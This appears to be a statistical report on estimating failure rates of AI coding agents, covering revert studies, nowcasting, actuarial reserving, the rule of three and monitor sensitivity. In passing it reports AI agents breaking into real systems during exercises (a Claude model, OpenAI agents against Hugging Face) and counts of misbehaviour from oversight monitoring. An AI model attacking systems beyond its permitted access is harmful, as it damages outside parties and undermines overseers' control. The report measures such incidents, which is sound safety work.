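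A *revert*, which undoes a change altogether, is a stronger sign of failure than an edit. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts within 90 days of the merge:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Human | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

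Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans, and in opposite directions. An average across all agents would mostly reflect Codex, which supplied about three quarters of the agents' pull requests in the table.

The counts have weaknesses. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This misses bad code that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it could presumably count the revert of a different change to the same file. The human pull requests also came from 810 repositories with only 9,750 agent pull requests in total, so most of the Codex pull requests must have come from other repositories. Codex's low revert rate may therefore partly reflect the projects that used it.

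### Why the studies disagree

The table summarises the main comparisons of agents and humans.

| Study | What counts as an event | Unit | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Any change | Line | Up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.11, not significant |
| Xia and Miller | Corrective change | Line | Up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.49 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change | Line, with equal weight for each pull request | At least 5 months | Hazard ratio 0.83 |
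| Popescu and colleagues | Loss of any added line | Commit | Up to 3 weeks | Fewer agent commits intact |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fix | Pull request | 30 days | 3.68% for agents, 2.34% for humans |
| Kraishan | Revert | Pull request | 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5% for agents, 11.5% for humans |

Some of these results are compatible. Agents' lines of code can last as long as human lines and still need more bug fixes if developers change them less often for other reasons. Xia and Miller found that developers did change agents' lines less often for formatting, build settings and releases.

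The choice of weights explains part of the remaining disagreement. Rahman and colleagues give the example of an invented repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. Developers changed 91% of the human code if every line has equal weight, but only 1% if every pull request does. In the real data, a single pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines. An analyst estimating an agent's failure rate should choose the unit that matches the decision. For most users, that unit will be the completed task.

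Devin and the supervised assistants also differ in when their code was merged. The pull requests in *Will It Survive?* came from the first seven months of 2025, and the median merge date was 18 June for the assistants but 9 April for humans and Devin. When Rahman and colleagues kept only code merged from 16 May onwards, Devin's hazard ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.61, so the apparent gap between Devin and the assistants may be partly due to timing. Comparing code from the same repository and month would be the natural check, but only 128 of the 657 repository-month combinations contained both agent and human pull requests. In that comparison, the hazard ratio for the assistants was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.24.

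The studies also cover different projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only repositories with at least 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Among the pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected, about 75% of those by Codex and 40% of those by humans came from repositories with no stars. Popescu and colleagues accounted for popularity when sampling commits but did not compare agents and humans within the same repository. The project can matter more than whether an agent or a human wrote the code. Xia and Miller found that nearly all the variation between projects in the hazard ratio reflected real differences rather than chance. The ratio tended to be higher in projects that merged more code without review.

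Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the code from *Will It Survive?* in 88 ways to see how much such choices matter. The choices changed the size of the effect for the supervised assistants but rarely its direction, whereas the result for Devin depended on them. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed Devin's code significantly sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for the similarity of lines from the same repository. Randomly shuffling the labels produced about as many significant differences as that adjusted analysis.

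Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five published studies to this code, and a single change of method altered each result. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference between agents and humans within repositories. But the finding that agents' code needs more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller's classifier scored 0.94, but they tested it on only 100 commits that one person had labelled.

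None of these studies gives a failure rate for a current model. The most recent code in them dates from May 2026, and they group it by product, although the companies kept updating the models behind each product. A company that wants a survival curve for its own agent has to use its own log, where similar outputs will again be a problem. If one customer's faulty setup caused 40 of the 106 failures in the running example, the analyst would learn little more about other customers from those 40 than from a single failure, and the standard error of 0.18 percentage points would be much too small. One remedy is to draw many random samples of whole customers, with repeats allowed, recalculate the curve each time and see how much it varies.

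## Correcting recent counts with the delays seen in earlier models

The new generation's survival curve stops at day 90, but the older generation's log covers 180 days. If the new generation's failures are discovered at the same pace as the older generation's, an analyst can use the older generation's delay curve to estimate how many have not yet been found.

### Dividing by the share already known

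The analyst starts with the delay curve of a generation whose outputs have all had time to fail. In the older generation, 40% of failures were known by day 30, 60% by day 60 and 75% by day 90. The analyst then divides each recent batch's known failures by the share expected to be known at that batch's age, and adds up the results.

| Batch | Outputs | Known failures | Share known at this age | Estimated eventual failures |
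|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2,000 | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| September | 3,000 | 36 | 60% | 60 |
| October | 5,000 | 40 | 40% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 106 | – | 200 |

The estimate is 200 failures in 10,000 outputs, or 2.0%, which is the true rate. For a real batch whose outputs vary in age, the analyst would divide the number of known failures by the average of the delay curve over those ages. The analyst needs a different method for a batch with no known failures, because dividing zero by any share gives zero.

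Dividing the simple rate by the maturity factor also gives 2.0% here, but correcting each batch separately works better when the failure rate changes over time. When October's harder tasks failed at 3% and the others at 1%, a single factor gave about 1.75%. Correcting each batch separately raises the three counts of known failures from 15, 18 and 60 to 20, 30 and 150. These add up to the correct total of 200, as long as failures on hard tasks surface as quickly as others.

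October, the youngest batch, contributes about 60% of the estimate's variance because each known failure from October counts as 2.5 failures, while each one from August counts as only 1.33. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. Nishiura and colleagues calculate the interval for an estimate corrected by a single factor by treating a share of cases equal to that factor as having known outcomes and ignoring the rest. For the new generation, their method gives 106 failures in an effective sample of 5,300 outputs, and the interval is again 1.6% to 2.4%.

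Both calculations treat the delay curve as exact, although it was estimated from only 200 failures. Accounting for the sampling error in that estimate widens the interval to about 1.5% to 2.5%. If the older generation had only 50 failures, the interval would be about 1.4% to 2.6%.

### Nowcasting and the chain ladder

Epidemiologists use the same correction, which they call *nowcasting*, to estimate how many people have recently fallen ill or entered hospital. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a day with 4 reported cases. If past delays suggest that 40% of that day's cases have been reported so far, the estimated total is 4/0.40, or 10. They offer free software for this because most health agencies still publish uncorrected figures or leave out the latest ones.

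The method came from insurance, where a company must set aside money for accidents that have happened but customers have not yet reported. Actuaries' standard tool is the *chain ladder*, which uses growth factors instead of shares. The new generation's table of failures by month and age is enough to calculate most of these factors. The August and September batches together had 40 known failures by day 30 and 60 by day 60, so the first factor is 1.5. The August batch had 24 known failures by day 60 and 30 by day 90, so the second factor is 1.25.

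No batch is older than 90 days, so the last factor has to come from the older generation. Its known failures grew from 150 to 200, a factor of 1.33, which actuaries call a *tail factor*. The estimate for October is 40 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.33, or 100 failures, as before.

This version takes only the tail factor from the older generation, so it is safer if the new agent's failures surface at a different pace in the first 90 days. However, its other factors are based on fewer failures (the 1.25 comes from only six late ones), so the 95% interval is about 1.5% to 2.5% even if the tail factor is exactly right.

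In German COVID-19 hospital data, Johnson and colleagues found that error was 4% higher when they estimated delays only from periods with complete reports than when they also used recent, partly reported days. Using only complete periods seemed to work better when delays were stable.

### Why a list of known delays misleads

A team with no older generation might try to estimate the delay curve from the new generation's known failures. Of these 106 failures, 80 surfaced within 30 days, 20 in the next 30 and 6 in the 30 after that. The curve would be 75% at 30 days, 94% at 60 and 100% at 90. Dividing by these shares gives 121 eventual failures, or 1.2%, barely above the simple rate of 1.06%.

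The true share of failures that surface within 30 days is 40%, and right truncation explains the difference. An October failure can be on the list only if it surfaced within 30 days, and no failure with a delay of more than 90 days can be on it. Growth in output makes the effect larger, because half of the generation's outputs come from October.

To correct for truncation, the analyst considers how likely each delay was, given that the failure had to surface before the data cut to be on the list. For a failure that surfaced after d days in an output that is now a days old, that probability is

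f(d) / F(a)

where f(d) is the chance that an eventual failure surfaces on day d, and F(a) is the delay curve at age a. Software then finds the curve that makes the recorded delays most likely. An October failure that surfaced on day 10 is compared only with other delays of up to 30 days, so it no longer counts as evidence that slow failures are rare. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, used this formula with Weibull-distributed delays to estimate how long cases took to reach the national records.

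We can make a rough version of this correction by hand, using the table by month and age. Of the 30 August failures known by day 90, 24 (80%) had surfaced by day 60. Of the 60 August and September failures known by day 60, 40 (67%) had surfaced by day 30. Multiplying the two shares shows that 53% of the failures that surface in the first 90 days do so in the first 30, which is correct because 40% divided by 75% is 53%. The chain ladder makes the same correction, since its factors of 1.25 and 1.5 are the inverses of 80% and 67%.

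Getting from 53% to 40% requires knowing how many failures surface after day 90, which can't be learned from the new generation's log. Charniga and colleagues also warn that even the method they recommend estimated delays poorly in simulated epidemics with very rapid growth and long delays. The same problem could easily arise for a new agent whose use is growing quickly.

They also advise against combining this correction with a separate one for growth. The two overlap, so using both makes the estimated delays too long. For an agent, this would make the corrected failure rate too high.

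### Leaning on an expected failure rate

Dividing by the share known becomes unstable for very young outputs. If the team knows about only 5% of a batch's eventual failures, each one counts as 20, and a single early complaint can change the estimate a lot. Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972), described an alternative that uses a rate expected in advance to fill in the hidden part:

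estimated failures = known failures + (outputs × expected rate × share still hidden)

With an expected rate of 2%, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method gives an estimate of 40 + (5,000 × 2% × 60%) = 100 failures for the October batch. If 52 failures had surfaced by chance instead of 40, this estimate would rise to 112, while dividing by 40% would give 130. Each extra known failure adds 1 to the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate and 2.5 to the estimate from division.

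Bornhuetter and Ferguson give the hypothetical example of an insurer that expects to pay $7.6 million for accidents in 1971. By the end of that year, customers would normally have reported about 60.6% of the losses. The insurer therefore sets aside the other 39.4% of $7.6 million, or about $3.0 million, regardless of the losses reported so far. Scaling up the $4.25 million reported would instead give a reserve of about $2.8 million. They recommend relying on expected losses when data are thin or volatile, or when a line of insurance is new, partly so that a single exceptionally large loss doesn't distort the reserve.

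The expected rate can also be wrong. Suppose the new agent's failure rate will eventually turn out to be 1%, half the older generation's 2%. Dividing each batch's failure count by its share known gives the correct 1%. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, with 2% as the expected rate, gives about 1.5%, which understates the improvement by half. This is a serious drawback when the estimate is meant to compare the two models.

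Something similar happened in Germany in January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant of COVID-19 was replacing Delta. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared eight nowcasting methods. One of them predicted the missing hospitalisations from the number of positive tests, assuming that the same share of infected people would go to hospital as before. Its estimates were too high that January, but it still had the best average score in the study at the national level, so relying on an expected rate can work well most of the time.

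For the October batch, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.13 percentage points with the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method and 0.32 with division. If the true rate is 2%, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method therefore has a smaller typical error than division as long as the expected rate is between about 1.5% and 2.5%.

Mack (2000), in *Credible Claims Reserves*, derived a similar rule for insurers, in which they use the expected rate while the share of claims known is below a threshold and the chain ladder once it is above. Some companies set the threshold at one half, but Mack advises estimating it for each line of business.

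Mack prefers a compromise that Gunnar Benktander published in 1976. It applies the Bornhuetter-Ferguson formula twice, using the first result as the expected total in the second calculation. With 52 known failures in October and a first estimate of 112, the second estimate is 52 + (60% × 112), or about 119. In Mack's example, where insurers have paid half of the expected claims, the standard error is 21.3% of premiums for Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 19.3% for the chain ladder and 17.3% for the compromise.

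The analyst can also take the expected rate for the youngest outputs from the new generation itself. Pooling its batches gives 106 failures in an effective sample of 5,300 outputs, or 2.0%. Actuaries call this the Cape Cod method. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) shows that the chain ladder assumes nothing about the total beforehand, Bornhuetter-Ferguson assumes an outside figure, and Cape Cod assumes a pooled one. A pooled rate is probably the best choice for comparing models, because the older model's failure rate doesn't influence it.

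### Do delays carry over between models?

The older models' delay curve may not fit the newer models. A more capable model may make fewer obvious mistakes, such as programs that crash at once, so a larger share of its failures may be subtle ones that surface late. People may also check its work less carefully. But the developer may have introduced better monitors that find failures sooner. The table shows how much the estimate varies when the analyst corrects the simple rate of 1.06% with three different curves.

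| Delay curve | Known by day 30, 60 and 90 | Maturity factor | Corrected rate | 95% sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 60%, 80%, 90% | 0.72 | 1.5% | 1.2% to 1.8% |
| Same as older generation | 40%, 60%, 75% | 0.53 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Slower | 25%, 45%, 60% | 0.38 | 2.8% | 2.3% to 3.3% |

Correcting each batch separately gives almost the same rates. The estimate ranges from 1.5% to 2.8% depending on the curve, and this range is wider than the sampling interval for any one curve. The analyst should report sampling uncertainty separately from uncertainty about the curve. More outputs would narrow the sampling intervals but wouldn't show which curve is right, and combining both kinds of uncertainty into one interval would require a probability for each curve. If the organisation tolerates a failure rate of at most 1.5%, the new model just meets that limit with the faster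 curve and exceeds it with the other two.

Correcting a group's counts with delays from a different population can make the estimates much worse. When Johnson and colleagues used national reporting delays to nowcast COVID-19 hospitalisations in each age group, the overall error rose by 14%. The error more than doubled for children under five, who had the fewest cases and might have been expected to benefit. Reports about them arrived sooner than the national average, so the correction was too large.

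The new generation's data offer some evidence about which curve is right. From August to September to October, the corrected failure rates rise from 2.5% to 2.7% to 3.2% with the slower curve and fall from 1.7% to 1.5% to 1.3% with the faster one. A steady rise or fall suggests that the curve is wrong or that the agent or its tasks changed. Here the trend is weak evidence, because October's rate under the slower curve has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

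The analyst can also predict how many failures will surface next month and compare the prediction with the actual count. With the older generation's curve, October should produce another 20 failures as it ages from 30 to 60 days, and September another 9, for a total of 29. The same calculation gives about 44 with the slower curve and 18 with the faster one. Even if the older generation's curve is right, chance could put the total anywhere from about 16 to 42. One month's count will therefore rarely show which curve is right, but several months of counts might.

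Neither check can detect a change that affects only failures after day 90. Suppose the new generation has more of these late failures, so that the shares known by days 30, 60 and 90 are 28%, 42% and 52.5%, each 30% lower than in the original curve. The corrected rates would still show no trend, and the prediction for next month would still be 29, but the eventual failure rate would be 2.9%.

When a team knows that detection has changed, it can adjust the old data to match. Laboratories in England added a day of processing to mpox tests from 30 June 2022, and later stopped processing them on Sundays. Overton and colleagues added these delays to older records before fitting their model. The share of later counts that fell inside the model's 95% intervals rose from 91% to 94%, and its estimates were less biased. A similar adjustment to the dates of first symptoms also reduced bias, but it worsened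 a score that combines the width of the intervals with how far counts fall outside them.

A team with a new monitor could run it on the older generation's transcripts and note when it would have caught each failure. The adjusted delays should also account for any additional failures the monitor finds, since these may take longer to detect than the ones already known.

When a developer introduces a new monitor, some batches are also already old while others are new, so a single curve for each generation can't represent the change. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) uses a model with separate terms for the date when a case began and the date when someone reported it. For agents, the first term could represent a change of model and the second a change of monitoring. The two are hard to tell apart if the developer introduces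 a new model and a new monitor on the same day.

### Backtesting on past data cuts

A team can test its method on older models whose failures are now known. It picks a past date when one of those models was still new and uses only the log entries that existed then. The delay curve must also be based on what the team knew then, usually from an even earlier model. The team then compares the corrected estimate with the number of failures that eventually surfaced. If such estimates often missed by 30%, an interval of plus or minus 20% for the newest model is too narrow.

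The German comparison by Wolffram and colleagues is a good example of such a test because the teams made their estimates in real time and the researchers published their evaluation plan in advance. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight teams estimated the final number of hospitalisations for that day and the 28 days before. The researchers compared these estimates with the figures available on 8 August 2022. Same-day counts included 50% to 60% of the hospitalisations eventually reported, so they were about as incomplete as the new generation's failure count.

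Most methods reduced the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%, and the best one by about 90%. Most estimates were still somewhat too low, and nearly all the teams' intervals were too narrow. This was probably partly because most teams ignored reports that arrived more than about 40 days late, although the counts still rose by more than 3% after 70 days. One team later extended its limit from 40 to 80 days, and its results improved. A delay curve that ends at day 180 would likewise miss any of an agent's failures that surface later, so the corrected rate of 2.0% covers only failures found within 180 days.

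The two methods with the most reliable intervals based them on the errors in their past estimates. An AI developer could do the same, which would allow for the kinds of changes in delay that have happened before, but not for a new kind of disruption. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in the state of Saxony suddenly became slower to report, and most of the nowcasts for Saxony were too low. The organisers knew about the problem and posted a warning on their website that no statistical method would have produced.

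Corrections can also be too large. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) applied the chain ladder to American insurers' data from 1988 to 1997 and checked the predictions against payments from 1998 to 2007. In the median portfolio, these later payments were only 70% of what the method had predicted. Industry changes in the late 1990s could explain this, though chance also played a part.

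Developers of AI agents will have few models on which to test this correction. Weekly data cuts from three retired models may provide a hundred comparisons, but they show how well delays carried over from one model to the next in only two or three cases.

### Different delays for different outputs

A single delay curve can also be wrong when the mix of work changes. Bornhuetter and Ferguson warn about this for car insurance, where commercial claims may develop more slowly than personal ones. If commercial business grows faster, a combined curve will underestimate the losses still to come. The same could happen with an agent's security flaws and crashes if one kind takes longer to find and becomes more common. Separate curves solve the problem if there are enough failures of each kind, but 106 failures are too few to split into many groups.

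*Delayed-feedback models* in machine learning let the delay depend on the characteristics of each case. Olivier Chapelle introduced the approach in 2014 for online advertising, where a customer may buy something days after clicking on an advertisement. For each click, the model estimates the probability that it will ever lead to a purchase and how long the purchase is likely to take. A recent click without a purchase is therefore only weak evidence that none will follow, and the evidence gets stronger as time passes. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) also uses machine learning to model both how often events occur and how long they take to be reported.

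For an agent, such a model could use the type of task, the size of a code change and the customer. It could then give a large change to security software a higher failure rate and a slower delay curve than a corrected spelling mistake. Fitting it would require data on many more failures than fitting a single curve, and its estimates would still rest on the assumption that patterns from older AI models apply to the new one.

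## When few or no failures have been seen

Suppose the team also tracks severe failures, which it defines as failures that damage a system outside the company. It has found none in the new generation's 10,000 outputs, but the true rate may still be above zero. If one output in 100,000 caused such damage, the team would still have about a 90% chance of finding none in 10,000. At that rate, a million outputs from the same agent would include about ten severe failures.

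*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also predicts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying volume by failure probability. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish.

### The rule of three

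If outputs fail independently at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n outputs contain no failures, the exact binomial 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to exp(−np), the chance of no failures under a Poisson distribution. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 outputs. If the rate varies between outputs, the limit applies to the average.

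*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. It credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and restricts it to samples of more than 30. At 30 cases the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, but at 10 cases the rule gives 30% and the formula 26%.

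The limit means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.03% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%. The limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.

### Allowing for delay and missed failures

The 0.03% limit assumes that the team already knows about every severe failure in the 10,000 outputs. With a maturity factor of 0.53, the effective sample is 10,000 × 0.53, or 5,300 outputs, and the expected number of known severe failures is 5,300p, where p is the severe failure rate. The chance of seeing none falls to 5% when p is 3/5,300, so the limit rises to 0.057%.

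If reviewers recognise only 70% of severe failures, the expected number falls to 3,710p and the limit rises to 0.081%.

| Upper limit | Calculation | Assumptions, besides independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030% | 3 / 10,000 | The team already knows about every severe failure |
| 0.057% | 3 / (10,000 × 0.53) | Severe failures surface as quickly as the older generation's failures did, and reviewers recognise them all |
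| 0.081% | 3 / (10,000 × 0.53 × 0.70) | As above, but reviewers recognise 70%, whatever the output's age |

Both corrections leave an estimate of zero at zero, so a team that reported only a corrected rate would report 0% no matter how little it had checked.

The delay assumption is probably the weakest, because the older generation's delay curve comes mostly from ordinary failures, and severe ones may take longer to surface. The January break-in by a Claude model, for example, was not discovered for at least six months. With the slower curve considered earlier, which gave a maturity factor of 0.38, the last limit would be 0.11%. If severe failures never surfaced before day 90, the new generation's clean record would provide no evidence about their rate.

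The 70% should be the share of failures that reviewers would eventually recognise. If it came from a test of how many they recognise within 30 days, it would already reflect some of the delay, so applying both corrections would make the limit too high.

When a few failures have been seen, the analyst finds the expected number of failures that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Dividing this number by the effective sample size gives the upper limit on the failure rate.

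| Severe failures known | Limit on expected number | With 10,000 outputs | With 5,300 | With 3,710 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.030% | 0.057% | 0.081% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.047% | 0.090% | 0.128% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.063% | 0.119% | 0.170% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.078% | 0.146% | 0.209% |

### False alarms and misses

A detector that also raises false alarms needs a different correction. The share of outputs that it flags is

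share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

When failures are rare, a small error in a monitor's false-alarm rate can change the estimated failure rate more than a large error in its sensitivity. Suppose a monitor with 70% sensitivity flags 120 of 10,000 outputs, or 1.2%. If it flags 0.5% of good outputs, the corrected failure rate is 0.7% / 69.5%, or about 1.0%. If it flags 1% of good outputs, the corrected rate is about 0.3%, and with a false-alarm rate above 1.2% it would be negative.

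The correction is close to useless for very rare failures. If 5 of 10,000 outputs are severe failures, this monitor will catch three or four of them and raise about 50 false alarms. A better approach is to have people check every flagged output and count only the failures they confirm. If they never confirm a false alarm, the formula reduces to dividing the confirmed failure rate by sensitivity.

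Sensitivity is hard to measure when there are few real failures to test the detector on. For example, Anthropic's wider search found all four known break-ins again. That result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, because a detector that catches 47% of cases has a 5% chance of catching all four. Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% takes 59 real cases with no misses.

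A team can also have two reviewers read the same outputs independently. If one finds 20 failures and the other finds 12 of those 20, the second reviewer's sensitivity is about 60%. This estimate will be too high if some failures are hard for both reviewers to see.

A team can create as many test cases as it wants by planting known failures among the outputs, but this may overstate sensitivity. People tend to model planted failures on ones they already know about, and may make them more obvious than real ones. Reviewers may also be more alert if they expect a test, or if the planted cases make failures seem common. Epping and Caplin found that people miss a larger share of rare cases, which suggests that planted failures should be about as rare as real ones, though that makes the test slow.

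The estimate of sensitivity has its own sampling error. If the 70% came from reviewers catching 14 of 20 planted failures, its 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. Using 46% would raise the limit on the severe failure rate from 0.081% to about 0.12%.

### Failures that come in clusters

Independence is often doubtful for software because similar inputs can trigger the same fault. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic" when tests reveal no failures. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous use failed. The table applies their formula to 10,000 outputs without a failure.

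| Chance that the next output also fails after a failure | Average failures in a row | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.1% | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for any output | 1 | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 10 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% | 2.9% |

When failures come in groups of ten, 10,000 outputs provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. An analyst can't tell how strongly failures cluster from a record with no failures, so they have to judge this from other evidence.

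An agent's failures may depend on the customer or type of task rather than the individual order. Suppose the 10,000 outputs come from 25 customers and a severe failure depends entirely on how a customer has set up the agent. Then the team has tested only 25 setups, and the exact upper limit on the share of dangerous setups is 11%.

In Anthropic's July 2026 review of 141,006 runs, the six affected runs were clustered, with four belonging to one incident. In that incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, so every run of the exercise had the same flaw.

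| What is counted | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected runs, treated as independent | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Affected runs, allowing for clustering | 6 | 4.3 | 0.5 to 15 |

The first interval is too narrow, and the second estimates the rate of incidents rather than the rate of affected runs. The last interval uses a rough adjustment. The variance of the total is about 4² + 1² + 1² = 18 instead of 6, so the six runs carry about as much information as two independent failures.

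The choice of denominator could matter more than clustering. Dividing by all 141,006 runs is reasonable for estimating how often a break-in occurred in the reviewed work, but not how often Claude attacks a real system when it can reach one, because Anthropic says only that Claude "could have obtained internet access" in those runs. If only a tenth of them had a working connection, the second rate would be ten times as high.

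The rate also does not apply to ordinary use. The models ran without the public versions' safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked these actions, and they had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's post does not give the number of runs for each model, so the three models' rates cannot be compared.

### OpenAI's count for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Among tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), it found none at its highest severity level and about 1,000 at a moderate level.

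If we cautiously assume only 10 million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million for the highest-severity rate. The known rate of moderate cases is at most 1 in 10,000. Both rates are much lower than most agent studies could establish, but the first covers only cases that OpenAI's monitoring would have recognised. At 50% sensitivity, the limit would double to 6 in 10 million. OpenAI had no confirmed cases of this severity from which to measure sensitivity, and monitoring that reliably catches moderate cases could still miss severe ones.

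OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic at the time of the report. If the other 0.1% were all severe failures, the overall rate would be 0.1%, more than 3,000 times the upper limit from the rule of three. That is very unlikely, but even a few severe failures in the unmonitored traffic could outweigh the sampling error. The trajectories also came from a few models, so their failures may have common causes.

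The result covers OpenAI's own coding work during those five months and does not extend to other work or later models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation, a different setting from the coding work in the March count.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions, each in around 2% of sessions (about 170). Each rate is at least 200 times OpenAI's rate for moderate cases. The two studies differ in their users, units, detectors and definitions of severity, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are 200 times safer.

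### What earlier knowledge can add

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the failure rate before seeing the data. Unlike a confidence limit, the analysis gives the probability that the rate is below a given value. It also estimates a rate above zero even when no failures have occurred.

The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when there are few failures. With an effective sample of 3,710 and no severe failures, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.027% and a 95% upper limit of 0.081%. The Jeffreys prior, also common among analysts who want to assume little, gives 0.013% and 0.052%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for using real prior information partly because such supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results.

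Suppose experience with earlier agents is treated as equivalent to two severe failures in 20,000 fully followed outputs. Combining this with the new data gives an estimate of 0.008% and an upper limit of 0.020%. Most of that evidence comes from the earlier agents, so both figures could be badly wrong if the new agent behaves differently.

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao extend, requires only a partial description of the assessor's prior. For example, the assessor might state that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the weakest support for the system. Salako and Zhao add the assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent as further constraints. The method protects against overconfidence in the details of the prior, but not against an error in the assessor's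 90% figure.

Cautious limits can also mislead in later calculations. Suppose a task passes through five different agents, each with 10,000 fully followed outputs and no severe failures. Each agent's 95% upper limit is 0.03%, and adding the five limits gives 0.15%. But if the rates added up to 0.15%, the chance of five clean records would be about one in 3 million. The correct 95% limit on the sum is also 0.03%.

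*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three as pessimistic and notes that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using the whole distribution in later calculations. An upper limit is still suitable for deciding whether a single agent meets a safety requirement, but not for forecasting how many failures to expect.

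### How much testing a very low rate requires

Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million independent outputs without a failure. At the running example's pace of 10,000 outputs in three months, this would take 75 years. With a maturity factor of 0.53 and 70% sensitivity, the team would need about 8 million outputs.

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that software fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average about once every 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

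They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Agents rarely fit this description because, although a developer can run many copies in parallel, each run may take minutes or hours, and a failure may become apparent only months later.

Repairing faults during testing improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers removed faults. Reaching the second figure took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the first. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the remaining ones are harder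 to find and improve reliability less when removed. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. They argue that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure from the repair. Retraining an agent after a severe failure raises the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because retraining can change its behaviour on many other tasks. Its clean outputs from before retraining are then weaker evidence about the new version.

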